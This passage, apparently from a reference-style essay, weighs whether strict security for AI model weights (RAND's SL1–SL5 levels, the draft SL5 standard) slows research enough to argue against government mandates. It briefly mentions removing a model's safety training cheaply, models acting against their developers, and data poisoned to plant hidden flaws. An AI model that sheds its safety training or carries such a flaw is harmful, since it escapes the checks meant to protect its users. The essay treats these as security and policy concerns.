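# The research-speed cost of securing AI model weights, and its use as an argument against government mandates

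## What weight security is and why its cost is disputed

Weight security is the protection of an AI model's weights against theft. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training. They are stored in a file, terabytes in size for the largest models, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, keep most of these files private. Most outside observers doubt that the labs could stop a determined state from stealing them.

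Keeping such a state out would change how a lab's staff work daily and would probably slow them down. Opponents of government security requirements argue that a legal duty to protect weights that well would make the United States lose ground to its rivals, above all China. Supporters answer that a rival can catch up by stealing badly protected weights.

### What a copied file is worth

A model's weights are the product of expensive training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), whose terms nearly everyone in this debate now uses, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights also embody the data the lab gathered and the methods its researchers developed.

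Someone who wanted to rebuild the model would need all of that, but someone who copied the weights would need only the architecture (the model's structure before training) and computers to run it. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is compact and many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model of GPT-4's generation would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would buy roughly 15 trillion tokens of output. This comparison makes using a stolen model look a little easier than it is, since running one is cheap for a handful of people but takes a great many chips for a whole research programme.

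A thief could also retrain the model. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored largely in the weights, where a thief can undo them. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, previously worked on security at the AI company Anthropic. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said that his group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The group did not have to steal Llama 2 because it is an open-weight model, which means that Meta publishes the weights for anyone to download. Weight security has no purpose for open-weight models, so the dispute concerns models whose weights labs keep private.

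### The five security levels

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop. To develop it, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI labs, and listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, from stolen passwords to bribery to armed break-in.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
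|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies, a lab's own employees | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
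| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for SL3 describe outside attackers. An insider has far less money and skill, but already has access.

Between SL3 and SL5, the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold and the team a hundredfold. The budget figures probably understate what a state can do, because a state agency reuses tools and access built up over decades and pays only the extra cost of one more operation. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, but they can run the SL5 kind only for the handful of operations they care about most. Whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how high a priority it is for a foreign agency. Ladish thought it realistic to expect that the leading AI companies would be a very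 high priority.

From here on, strict security means SL4 and SL5, the levels the experts knew least about. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also describes SL5 more tentatively than SL4. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Disagreement about what these levels require explains some of the spread in the cost estimates.

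### Where the labs stand

Labs do not publicly rate themselves on this scale, so the public has to rely on outsiders' estimates. In February 2024 Ladish, who had left Anthropic more than a year earlier, made an "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In her talk *Security* (2025), given in May, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced labs starting on SL4 and some others well below. Thiergart co-leads a task force on SL5 and deals with the labs directly, but this too was a personal estimate. She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark already requires keeping them only on servers, so some labs fell short of SL2 on that point.

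The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rates the labs as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4. Taken at face value, the three estimates show the labs advancing less than one level in about two years. But different people made the estimates, each using their own criteria, and all of them wanted the labs to do more.

A lab's own rules provide better evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models, is supposed to cover. The list includes criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, but it includes state-sponsored programs only where they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic wrote that it expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. This coverage corresponds fairly closely to SL3, and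 Anthropic had no reason to understate it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It also reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks.

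### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Of the other things worth stealing from a lab, the most important for this dispute are its algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 study, calls them "algorithmic insights". They include new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training run, and methods for running it cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

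A secret of this kind may be tiny. Thiergart spoke of a couple of lines of code, and participants in the RAND workshop thought that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. A cap on how much data leaves a building can prevent the theft of terabytes of weights, but it can't stop an engineer from sharing an idea from memory. Protecting secrets therefore has to cover conversations, documents and travel, while protecting weights can focus on the machines that hold them.

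A thief also gains something different from each. Stolen weights are a finished model that works at once, while a stolen method is useless until somebody with enough chips, data and skilled engineers applies it. The method may then improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would not have had a new model to run, but would have had an advantage in training every later one.

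Because weights and methods are different assets, a lab can protect them to different levels, for instance SL4 for its weights and only the equivalent of SL2 for its methods. A figure for "the cost of security" that includes the cost of keeping researchers from talking to one another therefore covers more than the cost of guarding the weights.

### Mandates, voluntary security and testing

A security mandate is a legally binding government requirement that a lab reach a stated level of security. Most of the labs' current commitments are voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds commitments on weight security in eleven company policies, but the companies wrote those policies themselves and can rewrite them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign in 2026 that the US government would require anything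 further.

Industry and government can also make considerable progress by cooperating voluntarily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force that Thiergart co-leads, which brings together about 50 people from labs, data centres, chip suppliers and national security. The task force wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers what they would need to put in place. Thiergart has also suggested rewarding labs that reach a certain security level, for example with cheaper power or relief from building rules. All of these arrangements leave the decision to the lab, so someone who objects to mandates could still support them.

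A legislator could not simply copy the RAND tables into a mandate, because a law would need tests that an inspector could apply, and RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The law would also need a long schedule, since securing facilities and hardware supply chains will probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In public argument, people often confuse security requirements with pre-release testing, in which a lab or an outside body checks what a model can do before the public gets access to it. A test may find that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but it does not make the model's weights harder to copy, and securing the weights does not stop legitimate users from getting that help. Testing may delay a launch, whereas strict security affects research for as long as there are weights to protect.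 That period starts well before any launch, and the security applies even to models that a lab never releases. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, requires security controls during development for models at its highest risk level, whether or not the company ever deploys them. A politician's complaint that testing delays products is therefore not evidence about security's effect on research speed.

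### Three claims

Some purposes of strict security have little to do with who is ahead. Thiergart wants it partly to prevent sabotage, which would remain a danger even if China had caught up, and partly to contain a model that might act against its developer. The argument over research speed is only about the lead, meaning how many months of progress one developer or country is ahead of another. It rests on three claims.

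1. Strict security slows research.
2. The slowdown would hand rivals the lead.
3. Without strict security, rivals can steal the lead anyway.

The claim that security slows research is about the pace of work, which is a separate question from how much security costs. RAND expected the upper security levels to require sacrifices in productivity, but the loss could be large or small, and it could shrink as people get used to new tools. Ladish guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's total budget. A lab with money to spare might pay that and lose little time, while a cheap rule about who may see which experiment could delay its research by months.

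Whether the slowdown would let rivals take the lead depends on how large the lead is and which rivals are considered. A lab that adopts strict security alone falls behind every competitor that does not, including other US labs. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons" and considered it a reason for government to intervene. A mandate that bound all US labs equally would largely remove the disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones. The slowdown can therefore be an argument for a mandate when American companies are compared with each other, and against one when they are compared with China.

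*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that adversaries who stole weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". For that to happen, a rival must try to steal the weights and succeed, have the chips to use them, and get a model that is still near the frontier when it arrives. Strict security would prevent the loss only if it could stop the theft, and some of RAND's interviewees doubted that it could.

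A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Someone who thinks that security slows research but that the American lead is long would see little danger in a mandate. Someone who expects theft to succeed at every level of security would doubt that a mandate is useful. If security does slow research and theft does erase leads, the remaining question is whether a lab would lose more months to working carefully or to theft.

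## When a slower but secure developer keeps the larger lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known answer in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought theft would harm the United States far more than careful work would. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the superintelligent systems he expected soon afterwards. He considered AGI possible by about 2027.

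### The 10% argument

Aschenbrenner was replying to people who said that strict security would slow American labs too much, and he accepted that it would slow them. Suppose it slows a lab's research by 10%. A lab that accepts this alone may lose out to its American competitors, so its managers have a commercial reason to refuse. If every American lab accepts the same slowdown, none of them falls behind another, and the country keeps an advantage that foreign agencies can't easily take. He wrote that doing research at 90% speed and keeping it secret is "clearly better than retaining 0% as a national edge", which is what he thought would remain if rivals stole everything at once.

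He gave the 10% slowdown as an example, without a measurement to support it, and did not say which security measures would cause it. He described two very different packages. The first is the ordinary discipline of secretive trading firms, which he thought labs could adopt by themselves. The second includes data centres with no outside network connection, secure rooms for all research staff and government vetting. A 10% slowdown is more plausible for the first.

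He also answered people who expected the United States to stay ahead even after a leak. He argued that China might build larger computing clusters and proceed with less caution, so it could win with models that were only as good as America's. Even if America stayed just ahead, a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make the systems safe, while a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin. He gave no more direct estimate of how long the lead would be with and without theft.

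### Two labs and a foreign rival

Like Ladish, Aschenbrenner called the labs' position a tragedy of the commons. In a hypothetical example of the problem, labs A and B are level with each other and 12 months ahead of a Chinese rival. Strict security slows a lab by 10% for a year, so it loses 1.2 months of progress. For simplicity, the example assumes that strict security always works and that the rival always steals from a lab without it. After a theft, the rival is one month behind the lab it robbed.

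| Who adopts strict security | Lab A compared with Lab B | American lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | Level | 1 month |
| Lab A only | 1.2 months behind | 1 month |
| Both labs | Level | 10.8 months |

Lab A does worst when it acts alone, falling 1.2 months behind Lab B and 0.2 months behind the rival. The country gains nothing, because the rival steals Lab B's model instead.

Managers who care only about beating the other American lab will always do better without security. They get 1.2 months ahead if the other lab adopts it and stay level if it doesn't. Managers who also worry about China might not want to give up a 10.8-month lead over China for a 1.2-month lead at home. But the larger lead depends on the other lab being secure too, and they would find it hard to be sure of that.

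AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, argues that companies will reasonably suspect one another of cutting corners on security, because their security is opaque and they have no good way to prove its level. The company policies it quotes reflect this concern. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The one possible advantage the newsletter sees in adopting SL5 alone is that the company might become the US government's preferred partner.

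Economists get similar results for races in which the technology itself could cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each race ahead or hold back while safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so either racing or mutual restraint can persist. Restraint becomes harder when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

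There is also a little behavioural evidence. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The experiment did not involve theft of weights, but it suggests that a lab in second or third place would be the most likely to skip security. A thief might be content with the second-best American model. Having more labs probably makes this worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

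A mandate would keep the two labs level, and government inspections could give each the assurance it can't get by itself. Regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom in this way, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, but this is difficult beyond a state's own borders. In the invented case, the mandate still takes 1.2 months off both labs' lead over China, but this is worthwhile because theft was certain and would have taken off 11 months.

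### The break-even chance of theft

In practice, theft is not certain, and the lead may be shorter than 12 months. Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90% with 0% doesn't help here because it compares research speeds, not leads. A lab that works at 90% speed for two years loses 2.4 months of progress, and its lead over a rival working at full speed shrinks by the same amount. Whether security is worth that loss depends on how likely a theft is and how many months of the lead it would erase.

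The following model is this reference's own illustration. It uses six quantities:

- L is the lab's lead at the start, in months.
- s is the slowdown from strict security.
- T is the number of months for which the security measures apply.
- p is the chance that the rival steals the weights in that time if the lab lacks strict security.
- q is the chance that it steals them despite strict security.
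- r is the lead that remains after a theft, in months.

The rival moves at the speed of a lab without a slowdown, so the lead stays at L if nothing happens. The expected leads at the end of the period are then:

With strict security: (1 − q)(L − sT) + qr

Without it: (1 − p)L + pr

Suppose first that strict security never fails, so that q is zero. Security then gives the larger expected lead when L − sT is greater than L − p(L − r), which simplifies to:

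p > sT / (L − r)

The break-even chance of theft is the months of lead lost to the slowdown divided by the months lost to a theft. If the slowdown takes away a quarter as much lead as a theft would, working securely preserves more lead on average when the chance of theft exceeds one in four.

If security sometimes fails, leaving a probability q of theft, the chance of theft without security must exceed x + q(1 − x) rather than just x, the fraction above. The table gives the thresholds for a theft that leaves a lead of one month.

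| Lead (L) | Slowdown (s) | Duration (T) | Months lost to slowdown | Threshold for p if q = 0 | If q = 5% | If q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 12 months | 1.2 | 24% | 28% | 62% |
| 6 months | 10% | 24 months | 2.4 | 48% | 51% | 74% |
| 24 months | 10% | 24 months | 2.4 | 10% | 15% | 55% |
| 6 months | 30% | 24 months | 7.2 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

With a two-year lead, a 10% slowdown is a small loss compared with the protection it gives against theft. With a six-month lead over the same period, the chance of theft has to be about 50% before the slowdown is worthwhile. If the slowdown is 30%, the secure lab loses its six-month lead and finishes 1.2 months behind its rival. An insecure lab would still be a month ahead even if theft were certain, so someone who cares only about the lead should prefer the theft to the slowdown.

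The threshold rises from 24% to 48% between the top two rows mostly because a thief with two years has twice as many chances. If the risk is the same every month, the thresholds are about 2.3% a month in the one-year case and 2.7% in the two-year case. For the two-year lead, the threshold is only about 0.5% a month.

Rearranging the formula gives the largest slowdown worth accepting. If perfect security would remove a 50% chance of theft over two years, a lab that is six months ahead should accept a slowdown of up to about 10%, and one that is 24 months ahead should accept up to 48%. The lab with the longer lead should therefore accept security whether it slows research by 10% or 30%, but for the lab with the shorter lead the difference matters a great deal.

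The argument holds easily on Aschenbrenner's own assumptions. He assumed that theft would cut a lead of one to two years to one or two months, which puts the threshold probability of theft for a two-year, 10% slowdown between 10% and 24%, and he thought theft was close to certain. A shorter lead raises the threshold. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, mentions expert estimates that China is 7 to 10 months behind, which would put the threshold between 27% and 40%. The "90% against 0%" argument therefore holds when the lead is long or theft is likely, and it can fail when neither is true.

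### Who provides the security

The last column of the table matters more for a mandate than it might seem. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimates that even if a lab made an all-out private effort to protect its AGI weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. By the same estimate, reducing the chance of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project.

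If the expert is right, a law that only ordered private labs to protect themselves might leave q at 50% or higher. The labs would slow down and still face a large risk of theft. With a six-month lead and a 10% slowdown lasting two years, the law would then be justified only if the chance of theft without it were at least 74%. Government help with vetting, intelligence and physical protection could bring that threshold back towards 50%, if it didn't slow the labs further. The estimate comes secondhand from one person, and it concerns a future in which China wants the weights more than anything else. But it means that a supporter of mandates can't simply set q to zero.

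### A single theft or a steady leak

The model treats theft as a single event, which fits the theft of weights. Algorithmic secrets can leak continuously, and Aschenbrenner was at least as worried about them. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the algorithmic secrets behind them would do little for China, but that the labs were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI.

For a steady leak, his comparison of speeds makes more sense. Suppose a Chinese lab keeps pace with American labs only because it learns their methods, and would move at half their speed without the leaks. If security stops the leaks but slows an American lab by 10%, then over two years the American lab makes 21.6 months of progress and the Chinese lab makes 12, so the lead grows by 9.6 months. The lead would stay the same if the rival could manage 90% of normal American speed by itself, and would shrink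 by 2.4 months, as before, if it could manage 100%.

Aschenbrenner expected that protecting research methods would slow the rival a great deal, because American research was far ahead and the leading labs had stopped publishing. But it would probably also slow the secure developer more than protecting weights alone, because it means restricting conversation too.

### Research speed and compliance budgets

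The slowdown in the model is a loss of research progress, which differs from a loss of staff productivity because progress also depends on computing power. AI Lab Watch supposes that making a company's employees ten times faster would make its overall progress only about three times faster. If the same relationship held for small changes, a 10% loss of staff productivity would slow progress by about 5%.

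A loss of research speed also differs from a cost measured as a share of the budget. In late 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety regulation would reduce America's AI lead over China, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold, which he equated to a lead of one to two years, and the cost of the main safety bills at 1% to 2% of the cost of training a model. America could then train a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best instead of ten times. By his conversion from computing power to time, that would shorten the lead by three to six days.

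A 10% slowdown over two years loses more than ten times as much, so his reassuring answer doesn't apply to strict security. The bills he considered deal mainly with testing and disclosure. Even for those, he first estimated the direct cost of testing at a thousandth of the training budget, then raised the estimate tenfold after people at AI labs told him that most of the cost came from complexity, personnel and delay. A reply, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objects that direct costs are a poor guide. Facebook's roughly 2,000 legal staff make up 2.5% of its employees, but the post argues that they slow the business by much more. Most of the burden of strict security would be delay, so a budget figure probably understates it badly.

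### Costs and benefits outside the model

The value of a month's lead may change over time. The scenario that worried Aschenbrenner most was the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, just before an "intelligence explosion" in which such models rapidly improve their successors. China could use the stolen model to start its own explosion even if it had been far behind. If AI made research five times faster, a two-month lead would equal ten months of progress at the earlier speed. A theft or a slowdown at that moment could therefore do much more damage than one two years earlier, a difference that a single probability for the whole period doesn't capture.

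The model also includes only theft by the main rival. If North Korea stole the weights, the American lead over China would not immediately change, so the model would show no loss. Aschenbrenner considered such a theft a large loss because he expected superintelligence to help its owners invent new weapons of mass destruction. He pointed out that the United States works hard to keep nuclear weapons from small hostile states even though it would stay far ahead of them. Someone who shares this concern could support a mandate that fails the break-even test.

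A secure lead may also allow less safety work than its length suggests. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal essay from a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that strict security would slow safety research too, and possibly more than other research. Much current safety work consists of probing the most capable models, and a lab can't give many people wide access to them without raising the risk of theft. If security slowed safety research by 10%, a 12-month lead would allow as much of it as 10.8 months at full speed, but only six months' worth if security halved its speed.

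Stopping weight theft does not guarantee that a developer keeps the rest of its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than weight theft can also eliminate a substantial part of that lead.

Rivals may react to better security, too. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, argues that winning a race is less valuable, and losing one less terrible, when weights can be stolen. Securing them raises the stakes and gives both sides a reason to hurry. The post presents this effect as plausible but doesn't claim it is likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) raises a graver possibility about an American superintelligence project. If espionage works, rivals may keep pace with the project, and if it doesn't, they may turn to military force. The model counts a longer lead as a pure gain, but on this view it would also bring some risk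 of war.

### Gradual tightening or a late crackdown

Aschenbrenner also argued for starting early because he expected the US government to eventually find the labs' weak security intolerable and demand protection against state attackers, perhaps just before superintelligence. Labs starting from nothing would then slow down far more than labs that had tightened their security step by step.

In a hypothetical comparison, a lab that accepts a 5% slowdown for 24 months loses 1.2 months. A lab that does nothing for 18 months and then suffers a 40% slowdown for six months under a crackdown loses 2.4 months. This assumes that the crackdown will come, which Aschenbrenner called inevitable. If its chance is only 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 1.2 months, the same as from starting early.

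The schedules probably understate how much gradual tightening slows research, because a well-prepared lab would still have to work under strict rules at the end. If it lost 5% of its speed for 18 months and 20% for the last six, it would lose 2.1 months in total, and the saving would shrink to 0.3 months. But the lab that waits leaves its weights and methods open to theft for 18 months, which a comparison of slowdowns doesn't include.

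A stronger reason to start early is that a quick crackdown may not be possible. Aschenbrenner thought weight security would need new hardware and radically different computing clusters, which would take years to prepare. AI Lab Watch, based on conversations with security specialists, says that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds that staff habits take time to change, so a security team can't expect everyone to use a new system the day after designing it. A government that demanded SL5 at short notice might have to choose between letting an insecure lab continue and stopping its work. A lab that was six months ahead would lose its whole lead if it stopped for six months.

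Labs could also prepare early without yet working under the full restrictions. In May 2025 Thiergart said her task force aimed to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years. AI Lab Watch recommends the same approach and suggests starting with work that AI tools won't greatly speed up later. Preparation takes money and engineers, but most researchers could work at close to full speed until the lab switched over. The lab would have to judge when to switch, and its weights might be stolen before it did.

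In a related argument, Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that governments overreact after disasters, so modest safety rules that make a disaster less likely may save the industry from much harsher ones. He has in mind something like the effect of the September 11 attacks on aviation. A public and damaging theft of weights could plausibly provoke a similar reaction.

### Espionage in formal race models

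Most formal models of AI races are about developers who trade safety for speed. In an early one, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move at speed 1, while those who ignore them move faster. A 10% slowdown would fit this model, making the careless developer about 1.11 times as fast as the careful one. But in the model only the careless developer bears the risk, whereas a theft from one American lab can make all American labs lose their lead.

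*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models espionage only as a way to learn a rival's capability, not as a way to acquire it. In the model, two states compete to introduce a powerful technology. Each has a fixed level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety, which here means avoiding a disaster that would hurt both. The paper compares races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public, and it mentions espionage as one way for capabilities to become public.

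The results still imply that theft can reduce safety. When capabilities are public and the better performer is certain to win, the leader's level of safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins. At an enmity of 0.9, a theft that cut the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 would lower the leader's safety from 0.67 to 0.33. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead leaves more room for caution.

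Secrecy can also be harmful in the same model, because a state that can't see its rival's capabilities may overestimate them. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 1950s missile race, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States responded by rapidly building missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the model, disaster is less likely when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when small differences in performance largely decide who wins. Strict security that hid a lab's progress along with its weights could therefore make a rival less careful.

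*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* applies this kind of reasoning to spies, who shorten the leader's lead and increase enmity. Both changes tend to reduce spending on safety. The essay also warns that secrecy may make AI systems more opaque, and that harsh countermeasures could drive scientists out of the more conscientious projects.

Other models let the laggard catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it draws level with the leader, which a theft could allow it to do. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader agrees to share some discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Theft would weaken such a bargain, since a laggard that can steal the discoveries has less reason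 to give anything up for them.

Theft plays a larger part in role-playing exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of its games. Players often stole in secret, and their victims learned late in the game that their earlier successes might have been worthless because they had not secured their systems. The players chose when to steal, and the games simplified how hard it would be, so the exercises are better evidence of how tempting theft is to a player who is behind than of how often it would succeed.

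## How the strictest security designs would change daily research

The earlier examples assumed a 10% slowdown. The real slowdown would depend on what strict security requires of researchers day to day. The most detailed public design is version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart's task force published in March 2026. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, although the task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

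The draft covers only measures that a lab has to plan years ahead. A lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security government standards, so this section doesn't describe every burden. The draft doesn't estimate how much any measure would slow research.

The Task Force mainly had in mind a lab that has almost automated its AI research, with models writing and running many of the experiments. It expects the best models at that stage to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. Each lab would decide which of its models were capable enough to need SL5 protection.

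### Working without the internet

An SL5 lab would develop and use its protected models on an air-gapped internal network, which has no connection to the outside world. Researchers today can look up a paper, install a software package or download a dataset in minutes. On the internal network, they could use only what the lab had already brought in.

Researchers wouldn't all have to move to the data centre, because encrypted links could extend the network to other sites, including an office in San Francisco. Each link would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. This setup would cost money but should take little of the researchers' time.

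Bringing in outside material would take longer. Under the draft standard, all outside data, including training data, code, images and test questions, first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools check it for hostile content, such as training data altered to plant a hidden flaw in a model. People then review what the tools flag, or at least a sample of it. If a lab brought in 10,000 files a day and the tools wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have 100 harmless files to clear every day. A lab could presumably reduce the waiting by keeping a screened copy of popular software on the internal network.

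The Task Force concedes that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and it lists the problem among its main open questions. Screening also does more to prevent sabotage than theft. Hostile code could help a thief, but the weights would still have to get past the air gap. A mandate aimed only at preventing theft might therefore need less screening than the draft requires.

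The air gap would also reduce a lab's revenue. The public could not reach anything on the internal network, so the lab could not sell online access to a protected model, though it could still sell less capable models from ordinary data centres. Labs use revenue to buy chips, so a long period without sales of the best model could eventually slow research.

### Working on the weights

The draft places the weights of protected models in isolated "Weight Enclaves" inside the internal network. Any work that needs direct access to the weights has to happen there, including training a model, running it, fine-tuning it (adjusting it with further training) and studying its internal workings (mechanistic interpretability).

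Only software that the lab has tested and signed may run in an enclave. The signature is a cryptographic mark that lets a machine check that nobody has altered the program since its approval. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves. Researchers often run a few lines of code, look at the result, change something and run the code again. In an enclave, each new version would first have to be tested and signed.

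How much an approval rule slows researchers depends on how long each approval takes. Suppose a project needs 30 successive versions of a program. If automated tests approve each one in ten minutes, the researcher waits five hours in total. If a human reviewer takes a working day for each, the researcher waits six weeks.

This would affect a long training run less while the run was going well, because the same approved code can run for weeks. But when something broke, the fix would need approval before training could continue, and thousands of expensive chips might sit idle until then.

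The rule extends to the AI chips, each of which would check the signature on every program it ran, including the small routines that carry out individual calculations. An attacker who controls the computer around the chip might still be able to leak data by combining approved routines that are harmless on their own. The draft suggests allowing only approved sequences of operations, or using larger routines that the lab has checked as a whole. Engineers who speed up training by rewriting such routines would lose some freedom to experiment.

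Under the draft, sensitive operations would also need approval from a second authorised person, and for operations on the weights at least one of the two people must be a "custodian" from the highest vetting tier. Today, an engineer with the right permissions may be able to copy a saved version of a model with one command. The lab decides which commands the rule covers. Researchers will rarely notice it if it covers only copying weights and handling encryption keys, but if it covers starting every job, they will often wait for a custodian unless the lab pays for enough of them to be available at all hours.

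### Vetting and secure rooms

Ordinary background checks on new staff look at criminal records and past employment. The Task Force's draft would put every position in one of five tiers according to its access to protected models and critical systems. Everyone would complete a disclosure form based on the one for US government security clearances. People in the top two tiers and their references would also be interviewed.

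Staff would have to repeat their vetting every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. From the third tier up, they would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth tier also requires them to report travel, and the fifth also restricts where they can work after they leave. The lab would have to pay for the checks and wait for them, although it could give new staff provisional access under extra safeguards.

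Some good researchers would refuse these conditions or fail the checks. *AI Security Priorities* warns that overly restrictive vetting can slow research and deter talented people. It can also leave a lab dependent on a few cleared individuals. The Task Force doubts that private vetting alone would be good enough, and hasn't decided how to screen people who are not US citizens.

Every machine and terminal on the internal network would be in a secure area called a Red Zone. Red Zones follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where officials handle highly classified information, with soundproof walls, shielding against radio signals and entrances with two interlocking doors. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing, and allow windows only where safety codes require them. Researchers who now discuss results with colleagues in another city by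 video call would have to travel or write to them over the internal network.

The rules on who may enter could be the most disruptive part of the design. Only people in the highest tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Because every terminal is in a Red Zone, any researcher below the highest tier would need a constant escort to use the network. A lab with 50 researchers in the highest tier and 450 below it would need 90 escorts if each could watch five people, but only 50 people would be qualified to do it.

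The lab could instead clear most of its researchers to the highest tier. But that tier is meant for the people who look after the weights, and clearing hundreds of people to it would make the five-tier system less useful. A later version may well relax this rule, since the Task Force has invited evidence that could change its requirements.

The draft would also apply a different selection of the intelligence community's building rules to a lab that wants to protect only its weights and encryption keys from theft than to one that wants to protect its algorithmic secrets as well. A mandate limited to weights might therefore leave out some of the measures that make collaboration hardest, such as the ban on microphones.

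### Training at more than one site

The rule that each enclave must be in a single facility conflicts most seriously with current practice. A lab could have several enclaves, but no network could connect them directly. Data leaving an enclave would be subject to a transfer limit, and anything too large for it would have to be moved on encrypted disks.

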